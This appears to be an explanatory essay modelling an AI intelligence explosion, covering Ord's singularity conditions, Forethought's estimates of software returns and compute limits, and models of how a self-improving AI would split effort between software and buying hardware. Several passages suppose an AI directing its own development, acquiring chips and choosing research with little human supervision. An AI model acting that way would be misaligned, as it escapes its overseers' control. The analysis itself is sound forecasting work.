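Solomonoff's original model of runaway progress also required continued spending on computers. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that this would speed up as artificial computer scientists joined the human ones. He calculated that the singularity would take about 4.6 years if each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much computing as the whole human computer science community represented. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5.

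It is not enough for the generation time to shrink. Suppose the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. About 30 trips fit into the first four years and about 12,000 into the first ten, but the total time still grows without limit, so there are never infinitely many trips by any date. Ord's theorem puts this precisely. Capability has a singularity if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

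- **The generation times have a finite sum.** Ord calls this the Zeno condition, since infinitely many steps must fit into a finite time, as in Zeno's paradoxes.
- **The gains have an infinite sum.** Capability must eventually pass every finite level, though each gain can be smaller than the last.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip takes 1/n of a year and each trip multiplies A by 2^A. Growth is enormous, but there is no singularity. In another, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. This produces a singularity despite the much smaller gains, because generation time falls slightly faster.

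Ord thinks it highly unlikely that people or machines could push generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and finding a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that feeds it instructions and lets it use tools, in seconds, but the easy improvements soon run out if the model inside stays the same. He therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity as the default outcome of strong feedback.

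In Ord's analysis, the doubling time can also fall towards zero without the singularity conditions ever being satisfied. This can happen if the loop always takes a year but its percentage gains keep increasing. Doubling time depends on both the loop's length and its gain, so a loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Ord therefore suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage of training on problems with checkable answers.

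### From acceleration to a plateau

If generation times have a minimum, acceleration ends before growth does. Ord considers it quite plausible that each trip round the loop would multiply capability by about the same factor, and he describes a trajectory with four phases:

1. **Human-speed exponential.** People do the research, and capability grows at a steady percentage rate.
2. **Acceleration.** AI takes over more of the work, so each trip takes less time and the growth rate climbs.
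3. **Machine-speed exponential.** The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is very fast, but its percentage rate no longer rises.
4. **Plateau.** Further improvements become scarce, growth slows down, and capability levels off.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the two exponential phases could differ. Suppose that each trip raises capability by 50%, the first takes a year, and each later trip takes 10% less time than the one before. If trips could keep getting shorter without limit, infinitely many would fit into ten years. If no trip can take less than a month, trips reach that minimum after a little over nine years. By then capability is growing about 130-fold a year, up from 50% in the first year, and it continues at that rate until something else limits it. If each trip added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, capability would grow linearly in the third phase.

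To model the plateau, Ord subtracts a term that is tiny at first but eventually dominates. The simplest case is dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. When A is far below K, growth is almost exponential. The amount added per year peaks when A reaches half of K, then shrinks towards zero. The ceiling might come from physical limits on computing, or from something less fundamental, such as a lack of training data.

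The intelligence explosion may not be over when acceleration ends, because growth in the third phase could still far exceed growth in the first. A shift of effort to resources would fit more naturally in the fourth phase, though even then more chips might raise K. Progress can also be dramatic without accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never increased, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

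### What measurements can tell us

The difference between these trajectories matters greatly for planning, but data from a limited period can't distinguish them with certainty. Whether a singularity exists depends on how f(A) behaves as A keeps rising, and researchers can only measure it at the levels AI has already reached. Progress could be disappointing for years and then speed up enough to compensate, or accelerate for years and then stop.

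For example, suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the simple power equation, this would look like the approach to a singularity. But if the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. Ord still counts rising returns as evidence for an explosion and falling returns as evidence against one, but he thinks this evidence is limited and that researchers should also look at how those returns are changing and how much further the generation time can fall.

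Noise makes this worse near a threshold. Exponents of 0.99 and 1.01 have almost identical effects over the range anyone could test, but growth eventually becomes slower than exponential at 0.99 and leads to a singularity at 1.01. Companies' internal tests and any regulation built on them have the same problem.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the measure. In a blog series about the singularity, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used the linear rise in chess programs' Elo ratings as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially over the same 30 years. But as Ord's chess example showed, the odds of winning grew exponentially too, since every 100 Elo points multiplies them by about 1.8. In chess, exponential inputs produced linear gains on one reasonable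 scale, but that doesn't establish that this scale is the right one for intelligence.

Singularities depend less on the choice of measure than growth rates do. If A goes to infinity at some date, so does log(A), even though log(A) grows far more slowly beforehand. But the choice still matters when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time a machine runs between failures. If an AI stopped making mistakes on some set of tasks, this figure would become infinite, while the percentage of correct answers would reach 100%. Ord warns that the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, works somewhat like the time between failures. It could go to infinity while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

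### One quantity, no purpose

Each of these models describes a single quantity, which its author calls intelligence, knowledge or efficiency, and leaves out what anyone does with it. The formula L = CA assumes that all the AI labour running on the available chips goes into improving AI, but the owners of the chips, or the AI itself, could assign some of that labour to designing medicines, robots or power stations.

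In the equations, moving AI workers out of AI research changes only the speed of progress. Suppose three-quarters of them leave to design mines and factories, and λ is 0.5. Research then goes half as fast, since the square root of a quarter is a half, but φ stays the same. If progress was accelerating before, it still accelerates, but from a lower starting speed. If nearly all the workers left, A would barely grow, even though φ had not changed.

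## How far could software improve on a fixed stock of chips?

The growth equations can produce almost any outcome, depending on the numbers put into them. Researchers at Forethought have tried to estimate those numbers for the software loop. They suppose that AI takes over all the AI research at a company and that the company's stock of chips then stays the same. If better software alone could still take AI far beyond human level, intelligence would rise a long way before the physical world changed much, as the first phase of a clean two-phase sequence requires.

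### Estimating the returns to research

Whether the software loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain why with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, one AI researcher writes a paper a month. Its first two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. The one after that takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers write in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so in the model infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

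Now suppose that each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, instead of one and a half times. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is a factor of two, where the extra researchers exactly keep up with the extra work and r is 1. In the accelerating example r is about 1.7, and in the slowing one it is about 0.6.

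Software could still improve quickly for a while even if each doubling took longer than the last. If software doubled in the first month after full automation and r were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. All five doublings together would improve software roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson think is comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from software and chips together. If r were 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

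To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, if cumulative effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 9, r is 12/9, or about 1.3. Most of the figures that Eth and Davidson use come from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
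| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, an optimisation method | 1.1 |

The computer vision estimate is the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, but its range runs from below the threshold to well above it. Epoch measured research effort by counting researchers, so the estimate would be wrong if their average quality changed. Epoch also measured the compute needed to train a system, whereas the toy model depends on the compute needed to run one.

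These estimates leave out some software gains. Cheaper training lets a company build a more capable model, and prompting, fine-tuning and better tools can improve a model after its main training run. Taking these into account, Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the software improvement may have come from having more chips to test ideas on. For a fixed stock of chips, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, which means software progress could either accelerate or fizzle out.

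Later work hasn't settled the matter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But when Ho and Whitfill used data on an AI company and attributed about two-thirds of its research output to computing power, the returns to adding researchers alone fell roughly threefold, to below 1. The result depends more on how much of the improvement in software came from people than on how fast software improved.

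Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the return to research at about 1. They assume that software efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have all tripled each year, so output has grown as fast as input. This return is for all research inputs together, so it isn't directly comparable with an r for AI labour alone. They also calculate that, for progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Even on a generous estimate from staff at Anthropic, the rise since early 2025 has been about 9% per point, though this rate appears to be increasing.

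### Simulating full automation

Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a simulation from estimates like these in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies the labour available for AI research by 900. It assumes that the company's computing power stays constant from then on, and that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or to understand how they work.

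The simulation draws four numbers at random, many times over:

- **Initial speed-up:** how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to software research (r):** 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **Distance to the software ceiling:** 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency.
- **Returns to parallel labour (p):** 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3. At 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace of progress by about 23%, because they duplicate some work and have to share the same chips.

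The initial speed-up is far smaller than 900 for the same reasons. A simple economic model gave a speed-up of 15 times. In a survey, five AI researchers' answers implied about 10 times when they estimated the total directly, but 28 times when they estimated each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because less advanced AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

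They reached their median r of 1.2 through a series of adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also produces more capable AI (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Further gains come after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger hardware arrives to design new algorithms for (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
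| Easy improvements run out before full automation (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months. Several of the other adjustments are mostly judgement. The upward adjustments nearly triple the original estimate and the downward ones more than cancel them, so a small change can move the result across the threshold. For example, toy machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7 for the capability gains from cheaper training, and human productivity studies suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden use 2, but with 1.7 the final r would be almost exactly 1.

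Davidson and Houlden report the results in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. A year of progress means roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute, and three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. The simulation gives a 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same progress in four months are 41% and 12%. They round the one-year figures to 60% and 20% and warn against relying heavily on the exact numbers. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

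### When the acceleration ends

After each doubling of software, the simulation works out how long the next one will take:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, 1/r is less than 1, so the exponent is negative and the next doubling is shorter. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and the doubling time stays the same. If r is below 1, the next doubling is longer. With the median starting values, 1/r is 0.833 and the exponent is 0.3 × (0.833 − 1), or −0.05. Since 2^(−0.05) is about 0.966, the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first.

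After each doubling, the simulation also lowers r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. An r that starts at 1.2 therefore falls to 1, the point where acceleration ends, after one-sixth of the doublings. With the ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings of training efficiency, acceleration would end after five or six doublings, when software is about 45 times as efficient as at the start. It would end after a gain of one order of magnitude if the ceiling were six away, and after 2.7 if it were sixteen.

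A fuller calculation from the published rule shows what happens next. The simulation measures software by how much extra AI labour it is worth, which Davidson and Houlden think has recently doubled every three months, compared with six for training efficiency. On that basis, ten orders of magnitude are about 66 software doublings. With an eightfold initial speed-up and median values for r and p, the rule gives:

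| Software doublings completed | r | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 11 days |
| 11 | 1.0 | 9 days |
| 22 | 0.8 | 12 days |
| 33 | 0.6 | 30 days |
| 44 | 0.4 | about 10 months |

At its peak, progress is only about 25% faster than just after automation, so nearly all the extra speed comes from the initial jump. About 31 doublings occur in the first year, equal to roughly four years of overall AI progress. After about two years, software improves more slowly than it did before AI took over the research, but by then it has gained around six orders of magnitude.

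This is close to the first phase of a two-phase sequence, in which intelligence rises rapidly on existing chips for a year or two and then slows down while still some way from the ceiling. But the result depends heavily on the starting value of r. Progress accelerates for a share 1 − 1/r of the doublings to the ceiling, so it would accelerate for 58% of them instead of 17% if r started at 2.4, and would never accelerate if r started below 1.

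The simulation also assumes that full automation arrives all at once. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which AI's contribution grows over five years before the research is fully automatic. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year was about the same, at 59%, but the chance of at least ten rose to 32%. They attribute this rise to assuming higher returns and a more distant ceiling, because this version starts earlier, when more improvements remain to be found.

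### How high is the ceiling?

There must be a limit to what software can get out of a given amount of computing power. No program could make a pocket calculator think like a leading scientist. Eth and Davidson see little reason to expect the limit to be just above human level, because humans were merely the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

Davidson and Houlden start their estimate of how far away the limit is by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes about 10^28 calculations. A human brain performs an estimated 10^24 over a lifetime of learning, so training the AI is about four orders of magnitude less efficient. They widen this to a range of two to six orders of magnitude to allow for uncertainty.

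Then they ask how much more efficient than human learning a machine could be. The brain learns from very little data for its size compared with language models, and correcting this might raise efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Clearer and better organised teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300. An artificial learner also wouldn't have to study poetry or history before learning to do AI research, and its designers wouldn't have to work within the physical limits of a skull. These and several smaller gains total 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI training and human learning gives the final range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

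They admit this involves a lot of guesswork. The largest improvement in training efficiency in the historical data they cite is about two orders of magnitude, for GPT-2 over three years. Even the low end of their range is far higher than that. The human brain may also be a poor guide to what engineers could achieve with a particular set of chips.

The assumption that r declines steadily is also a guess. Returns might collapse early if later improvements need huge experiments, or they might stay high until software is close to the limit. In the calculation with an r of 1.2, how r declines matters more than whether the ceiling is ten or twelve orders of magnitude away. If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take 3% less time than the last until software reached the ceiling and progress stopped abruptly.

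Different parts of the software may also have different limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity. No amount of AI research can make that code more than twice as efficient. Progress could therefore come in spurts, as AI quickly uses up the gains in one area and then has to find another.

### Do better algorithms need more chips?

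AI research depends heavily on experiments. According to an Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and about 10% to final training runs. If a company had millions of AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch made this objection precise with a formula that economists use for production. Davidson examines it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If computing power (C), research labour (L) and the pace of software progress all equal 1 today, and both inputs have the same weight, the formula is:

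pace = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with C fixed the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). The maximum depends very strongly on ρ:

| ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | no maximum |

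Erdil and Barnett used a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Economic estimates of ρ for other cases range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and nearly all of them imply a maximum improvement of less than 100 times.

Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. In studies of factories, the ratio of workers to machines typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could raise the ratio of AI labour to chips by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of workers who think faster or have better ideas. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because businesses eventually reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of, which fast-thinking AI might manage in days.

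His more direct reply is that research needs experiments, and better software lets the same chips run more of them. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can test twice as many such models. Davidson argues against the objection that only experiments close to the scale of the largest models reveal much. He points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power for a decade, so the number of experiments near that scale has fallen. Algorithms should have improved more slowly as a result if those experiments were essential, but their progress did not slow.

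Using today's mix of labour and chips as the starting point also creates a problem. Suppose a company had all of OpenAI's chips but only one researcher. With a ρ of −0.4, the same formula would imply that adding researchers could never make the company more than six times as productive. This seems absurd, so the formula gives a meaningful maximum only if we know how short of chips the company already is.

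Still, Davidson's case for a high maximum relies partly on judgement. Based on conversations with AI researchers, he thinks unlimited superhuman labour would speed up software progress at least tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of chips would matter little at first but a great deal after several orders of magnitude of improvement. He gives a 10–40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. His later simulation with Houlden sets ρ to 0, which assumes that labour and computing power can replace each other well enough that progress has no fixed maximum.

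Evidence from AI companies is limited. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues interpret the findings to mean that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive and suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and measure how much each achieves, or at least ask managers what they would expect.

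Even a company with enough chips for experiments might not have enough to benefit from what it discovers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others which found that training algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Some improvements, in other words, work only with a lot of computing power. To illustrate an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues use this model:

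capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power for training, and min(A, T) is whichever is smaller. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the company gets more chips. Reality is probably less rigid, but a version of the same effect would put the software ceiling much lower than comparisons with the brain suggest. An AI could then design excellent software but need new data centres to use it.

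### Training time and other losses

Large training runs can take three months or more. In the median calculation, software would double about eight times during one run, so the new model would be badly out of date by the time it was ready. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, the company could build a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. AI could also find improvements that don't require a new model, such as better prompts and tools.

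Davidson and Houlden tested this by assuming that the length of a training run must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it now takes six, because the extra one goes towards faster training. This barely changed the chances of at least three, or at least ten, years of progress happening in one year. But they assumed that training can keep getting shorter. If training time reaches a minimum, as Ord expects, the fastest growth would end then, even if software were still far from its ceiling.

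Other obstacles might come from the research itself. In his 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI will improve AI but lose efficiency in each round, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. One reason he gives is that AI is best at improving a single measurable score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert recalls that AutoML, software that automatically searched for better model designs, caused excitement during his PhD but never changed how he worked.

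A simple calculation supports this concern. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute for that process to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar model to explain why a burst of self-improvement might stall until AI also learns to speed up the harder part.

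Lambert also thinks that adding more AI agents brings less and less benefit. A researcher can make good use of three or four, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day. This objection is strong as long as people direct the work, but weaker once AI can choose its own research projects, as the Forethought simulation assumes. The share of research work that Anthropic's AI completed with only high-level supervision rose quickly in the months after the essay appeared. Lambert expects AI systems to have the same problem, because copies of one model tend to suggest similar ideas. The simulation partly allows for this by making each extra AI researcher less useful than the last.

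His remaining objection is that people will still decide who gets the chips, since companies are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of computing power without supervision. Their control would slow self-improvement, but it wouldn't limit what software could achieve. If progress depended on more computing power, the companies would also have good reason to buy it.

Assuming a fixed stock of chips makes the software loop easier to study, but few people expect the stock to stay fixed. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. A company whose software progress had begun to slow could sell access to its AI, buy more chips with the income and run larger experiments, which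 might find improvements it could not have found on its old chips.

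## How would an AI divide its effort between better software and more resources?

A company that sells access to its AI to buy chips has judged that, for now, more chips will raise capability further than more software research would. An AI in charge of its own development would face the same choice. Economists would treat it as an investment problem, in which each unit of effort goes wherever it adds most. The order of the phases then follows from how much software and hardware the AI starts with and how much effort it would take to get more of each.

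### A model with two inputs

Ben Hoffman works through the problem in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. His AI project can improve its own algorithms, or it can work for money and buy computers. Its capability is:

capability = S^α H^β

S is the quality of the software and H is the amount of hardware. If α is 0.5, a 1% improvement in software raises capability by about 0.5%. β measures the same effect for hardware and is unrelated to the β in Jones's equation. A more capable AI also gets more done, so capability determines how much effort is available to the project.

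Suppose that one unit of effort produces either b units of software or c units of hardware. Spent on software, it raises capability by a fraction αb/S. Spent on hardware, it raises capability by βc/H. If one of these is larger, all the effort should go there. The AI should do both only when they are equal:

αb/S = βc/H

The quantity S/b is the effort it would take to recreate the present software at today's cost, and H/c is the same for the hardware. The equation therefore requires the replacement costs of the two stocks to be in the ratio α to β. As long as b and c stay constant, the AI keeps that ratio by dividing its new effort in the same proportion, so software's share is:

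α/(α + β)

If α and β are equal, the AI puts half its effort into software. If α is twice β, it puts two-thirds into software. If chips are more expensive, the AI gets fewer of them for the same effort, but the split stays the same.

In balance, S and H grow at the same percentage rate, so capability is proportional to S^(α+β). The amount of software added each year is proportional to capability, so software grows exponentially if α + β = 1. If the sum is above 1, the model has a singularity, and if it is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. The growth exponent used earlier, φ, equals 2 − 1/(α + β).

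Hoffman points out that the same split maximises any quantity that rises whenever S^α H^β rises. In his first example, intelligence is the logarithm of S × H, so the best split is even, as it is when α = β, but intelligence grows much more slowly. The rule for dividing effort is therefore more robust than any forecast of speed based on the model.

### What an overhang does

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that is large compared with what the current software can do with it. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, that software and hardware cost the same, and that the AI starts with S = 1 and H = 100. One unit of effort would double the software but add only 1% to the hardware, so all the effort goes to software until S reaches 100. After that, half goes to each. If b and c are both 1 per year, the model gives:

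| Years | S | H | Capability | Share of effort going to software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 10 | all |
| 0.6 | 16 | 100 | 40 | all |
| 1.2 | 49 | 100 | 70 | all |
| 1.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | falls to half |
| 3.2 | 201 | 201 | 201 | half |
| 4.6 | 406 | 406 | 406 | half |

The overhang produces a pure software phase followed by a mixed phase. Capability rises by 50 a year throughout the first phase, so its annual growth rate falls from 500% to 50%, where it stays during the mixed phase. Someone watching only the AI's capability would see growth slow sharply before the AI bought any chips, and nothing unusual when it started buying them.

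An AI that started with excellent software and hardly any computers (S = 100 and H = 1) would instead put all its effort into hardware first, so software does not always come first in the model.

An overhang can exist even when all of a company's chips are in use. Suppose a company's software and hardware are in balance, and then AI takes over the research and makes software effort eight times as productive. That is the median initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. If effort spent on hardware is no more productive than before, the balanced amount of software for the same chips is now eight times as large. The company should therefore do only software research until its software has doubled three times.

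Real hardware loses value and takes time to build, so the AI would put some effort into it even during this first phase. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, assumes that computing hardware loses about 30% of its value to the project each year through failures and obsolescence. If the AI in the example bought no replacements for 1.8 years, its chips would keep little more than half their value. *GATE* also makes rapid expansion disproportionately expensive, because chip factories take roughly two years to build and their equipment is hard to produce quickly. An AI that expected to need many more chips in two years would therefore order some of them now, while most of its effort was still going into software.

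*GATE* also favours the software phase because better software improves every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips bought afterwards. The gain from software therefore grows with the existing stock of chips.

### A pure resource phase

A pure resource phase would follow only if α fell towards zero, so that further software improvements barely raised capability, as would happen near a software ceiling. If β stays at 0.5 while α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then 0.1, then 0.05, software's share of effort falls from a half to a third, a sixth and an eleventh. The share is somewhat lower than this while α is still falling, because the AI already has more software than the new balance requires.

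A sudden fall would move all the effort into hardware at once, but most models assume a gradual one. *GATE* multiplies the growth rate that research would otherwise achieve by the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, research is 90% as effective after the first, half as effective after five and 10% as effective after nine. In this model the ceiling makes software harder to improve, so b falls instead of α. Effort still shifts gradually, so a project would buy large amounts of hardware long before it stopped doing software research.

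The shift from software to hardware could also stall or reverse. If software progress comes in spurts, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, each new spurt would raise the return on software effort again, and the AI would move some effort back from hardware.

### What happens when chips get cheaper

Hoffman also considers steadily falling hardware prices and a growing economy that pays the AI more for its work. In both cases, each unit of effort buys more hardware every year. He concludes that software's share still stays at α/(α + β), but this is wrong under his own rule.

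To correct it, let c, the hardware that a unit of effort buys, grow at a rate g. The steps are:

1. The returns are equal when αb/S = βc/H, so the balanced ratio H/S is βc/(αb).
2. Since c grows at rate g, H/S must also grow at rate g.
3. If software grows at rate s, hardware must therefore grow at rate s + g.
4. Growing the software takes effort of s × S/b a year, and growing the hardware takes (s + g) × H/c.
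5. The balance condition makes S/b and H/c proportional to α and β, so the two amounts of effort are in the ratio αs to β(s + g).

Dividing through by s gives software's share:

α/(α + β(1 + g/s))

If prices are constant, g is zero and this reduces to Hoffman's formula. Falling prices reduce software's share. For example, if α = β and prices fall as fast as software improves, software's share is a third instead of a half.

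For example, suppose S and H are both 100, α = β, and a unit of effort has so far added one unit to either. Chips then become cheaper, so a unit of effort now adds 1.1 units of hardware. If the AI raises S to 110, H must rise to 1.1 × 110, or 121, to stay in balance. The software takes 10 units of effort and the hardware takes 21/1.1, or about 19, so software gets roughly a third of the effort.

Hoffman's derivation wrongly assumes that the starting stocks are already balanced at today's price. They were balanced at yesterday's price, so the AI starts each day slightly short of hardware and has to catch up. Hoffman recognises in his working that the ratio of hardware to software should keep rising, but his final formula omits the extra effort needed to raise it.

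The correction gets smaller as software improves faster. If α + β is 1 or more, cheaper chips make growth accelerate, so g/s shrinks and software's share moves back towards Hoffman's figure. If α + β is below 1, steadily falling chip prices turn slower-than-exponential growth into exponential growth, and software's share settles at α. For example, if α and β are both 0.4, the share is 40% instead of 50%.

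Both formulas describe an AI that considers only the immediate return. When prices are constant, this rule also yields the highest capability for any total amount of effort. When prices are falling, an AI that looked ahead would hold back on chips it could buy more cheaply next year. It would buy them now only if their immediate return exceeded that of software by g, the amount it could gain by waiting. In the example with α and β both 0.4, this raises software's share from 40% to about 52%. Cheaper chips therefore always mean more hardware per unit of software, but not necessarily a larger share of effort spent on buying hardware.

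According to *Superintelligence 6*, demand from AI might also push up hardware prices, which would encourage manufacturers to expand. Rising prices would make g negative. If α = β and prices rose half as fast as software improved, then under the short-sighted rule, software would get two-thirds of the effort.

### What company budgets can reveal

Cunningham and colleagues use a counterpart of the balance condition from standard economics to work out how much each input matters in AI research. If a company buys its inputs as cheaply as possible for a given output, and doubling every input doubles the output, then each input's share of spending, as a fraction, equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Detailed budgets could therefore show how much researchers, experiments and AI labour each contribute. Companies might be wrong about the best mix, but their budgets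 would still show what they believe it is.

The same authors mostly treat capability as depending on effective compute, the product of software efficiency and training compute, which makes α and β equal. Under the corrected rule, a project in balance at the recent growth rates of about 4.5-fold a year for training compute and threefold for software would put about 42% of its effort into software. This estimate is rough because some of the growth in training compute came from companies spending more on it.

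Actual spending is hard to compare with this figure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, but they found no data on how much companies spend running AI for research. Spending on chips is also hard to classify, because it adds resources but companies use most of their research computing power for experiments that improve software.

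Hoffman notes that a project can borrow from outside investors to buy hardware, but in his model it can't buy algorithms. With α = β, once borrowed money makes up half of the resources the project spends, the AI can devote all of its own work to software. From inside, this would look like a pure software phase, even though the project kept adding new chips.

### Would it be better to trade?

The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall thought that a self-improving AI would get most of its improvements from other people. In *Singularity, part 3*, a 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute, he argued that an AI should do whatever it does best and trade for the rest. For example, an AI that is good at software should write software and buy chips.

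He estimated that about 30,000 people were working on the science of intelligence, and that together they advanced it about as fast as computer chips were improving. A single human-level AI working alone would add almost nothing. It would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. It couldn't just wait until it was good enough to make progress alone, because the chip-makers would also be using AI to improve.

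Hall also doubted that an AI could put all its resources into improving itself. An AI that supports itself must pay for electricity, space and equipment, so he took its profit margin as the most it could reinvest and assumed a rate of 10%. He estimated that this was still 1,000 times the share of effort that human society put into improving AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments by pointing to earlier posts, including *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which uses bonds to show why the reinvestment rate matters. Someone with $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest who reinvests 80% of the interest gets growth of 4% a year. Reinvesting only 10% of the interest, Hall's rate, would reduce growth to 0.5% a year, and the money would take about 139 years to double instead of 17.

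But Hall says that his conclusion would hold even at a reinvestment rate of 100%, because it depends more on the comparison between one AI and a whole research community. He had argued in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that self-improvement without limit probably requires a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, since any individual, however fast, might get stuck in its own way of thinking. A company could run such a community itself. If AI multiplied a company's research labour by 900, as Forethought's simulation assumes, a company with 100 researchers would have the equivalent of 90,000, three times as many as in Hall's whole field. Trade would still help, but the company could no longer expect to learn most things from outsiders unless they had also automated their research.

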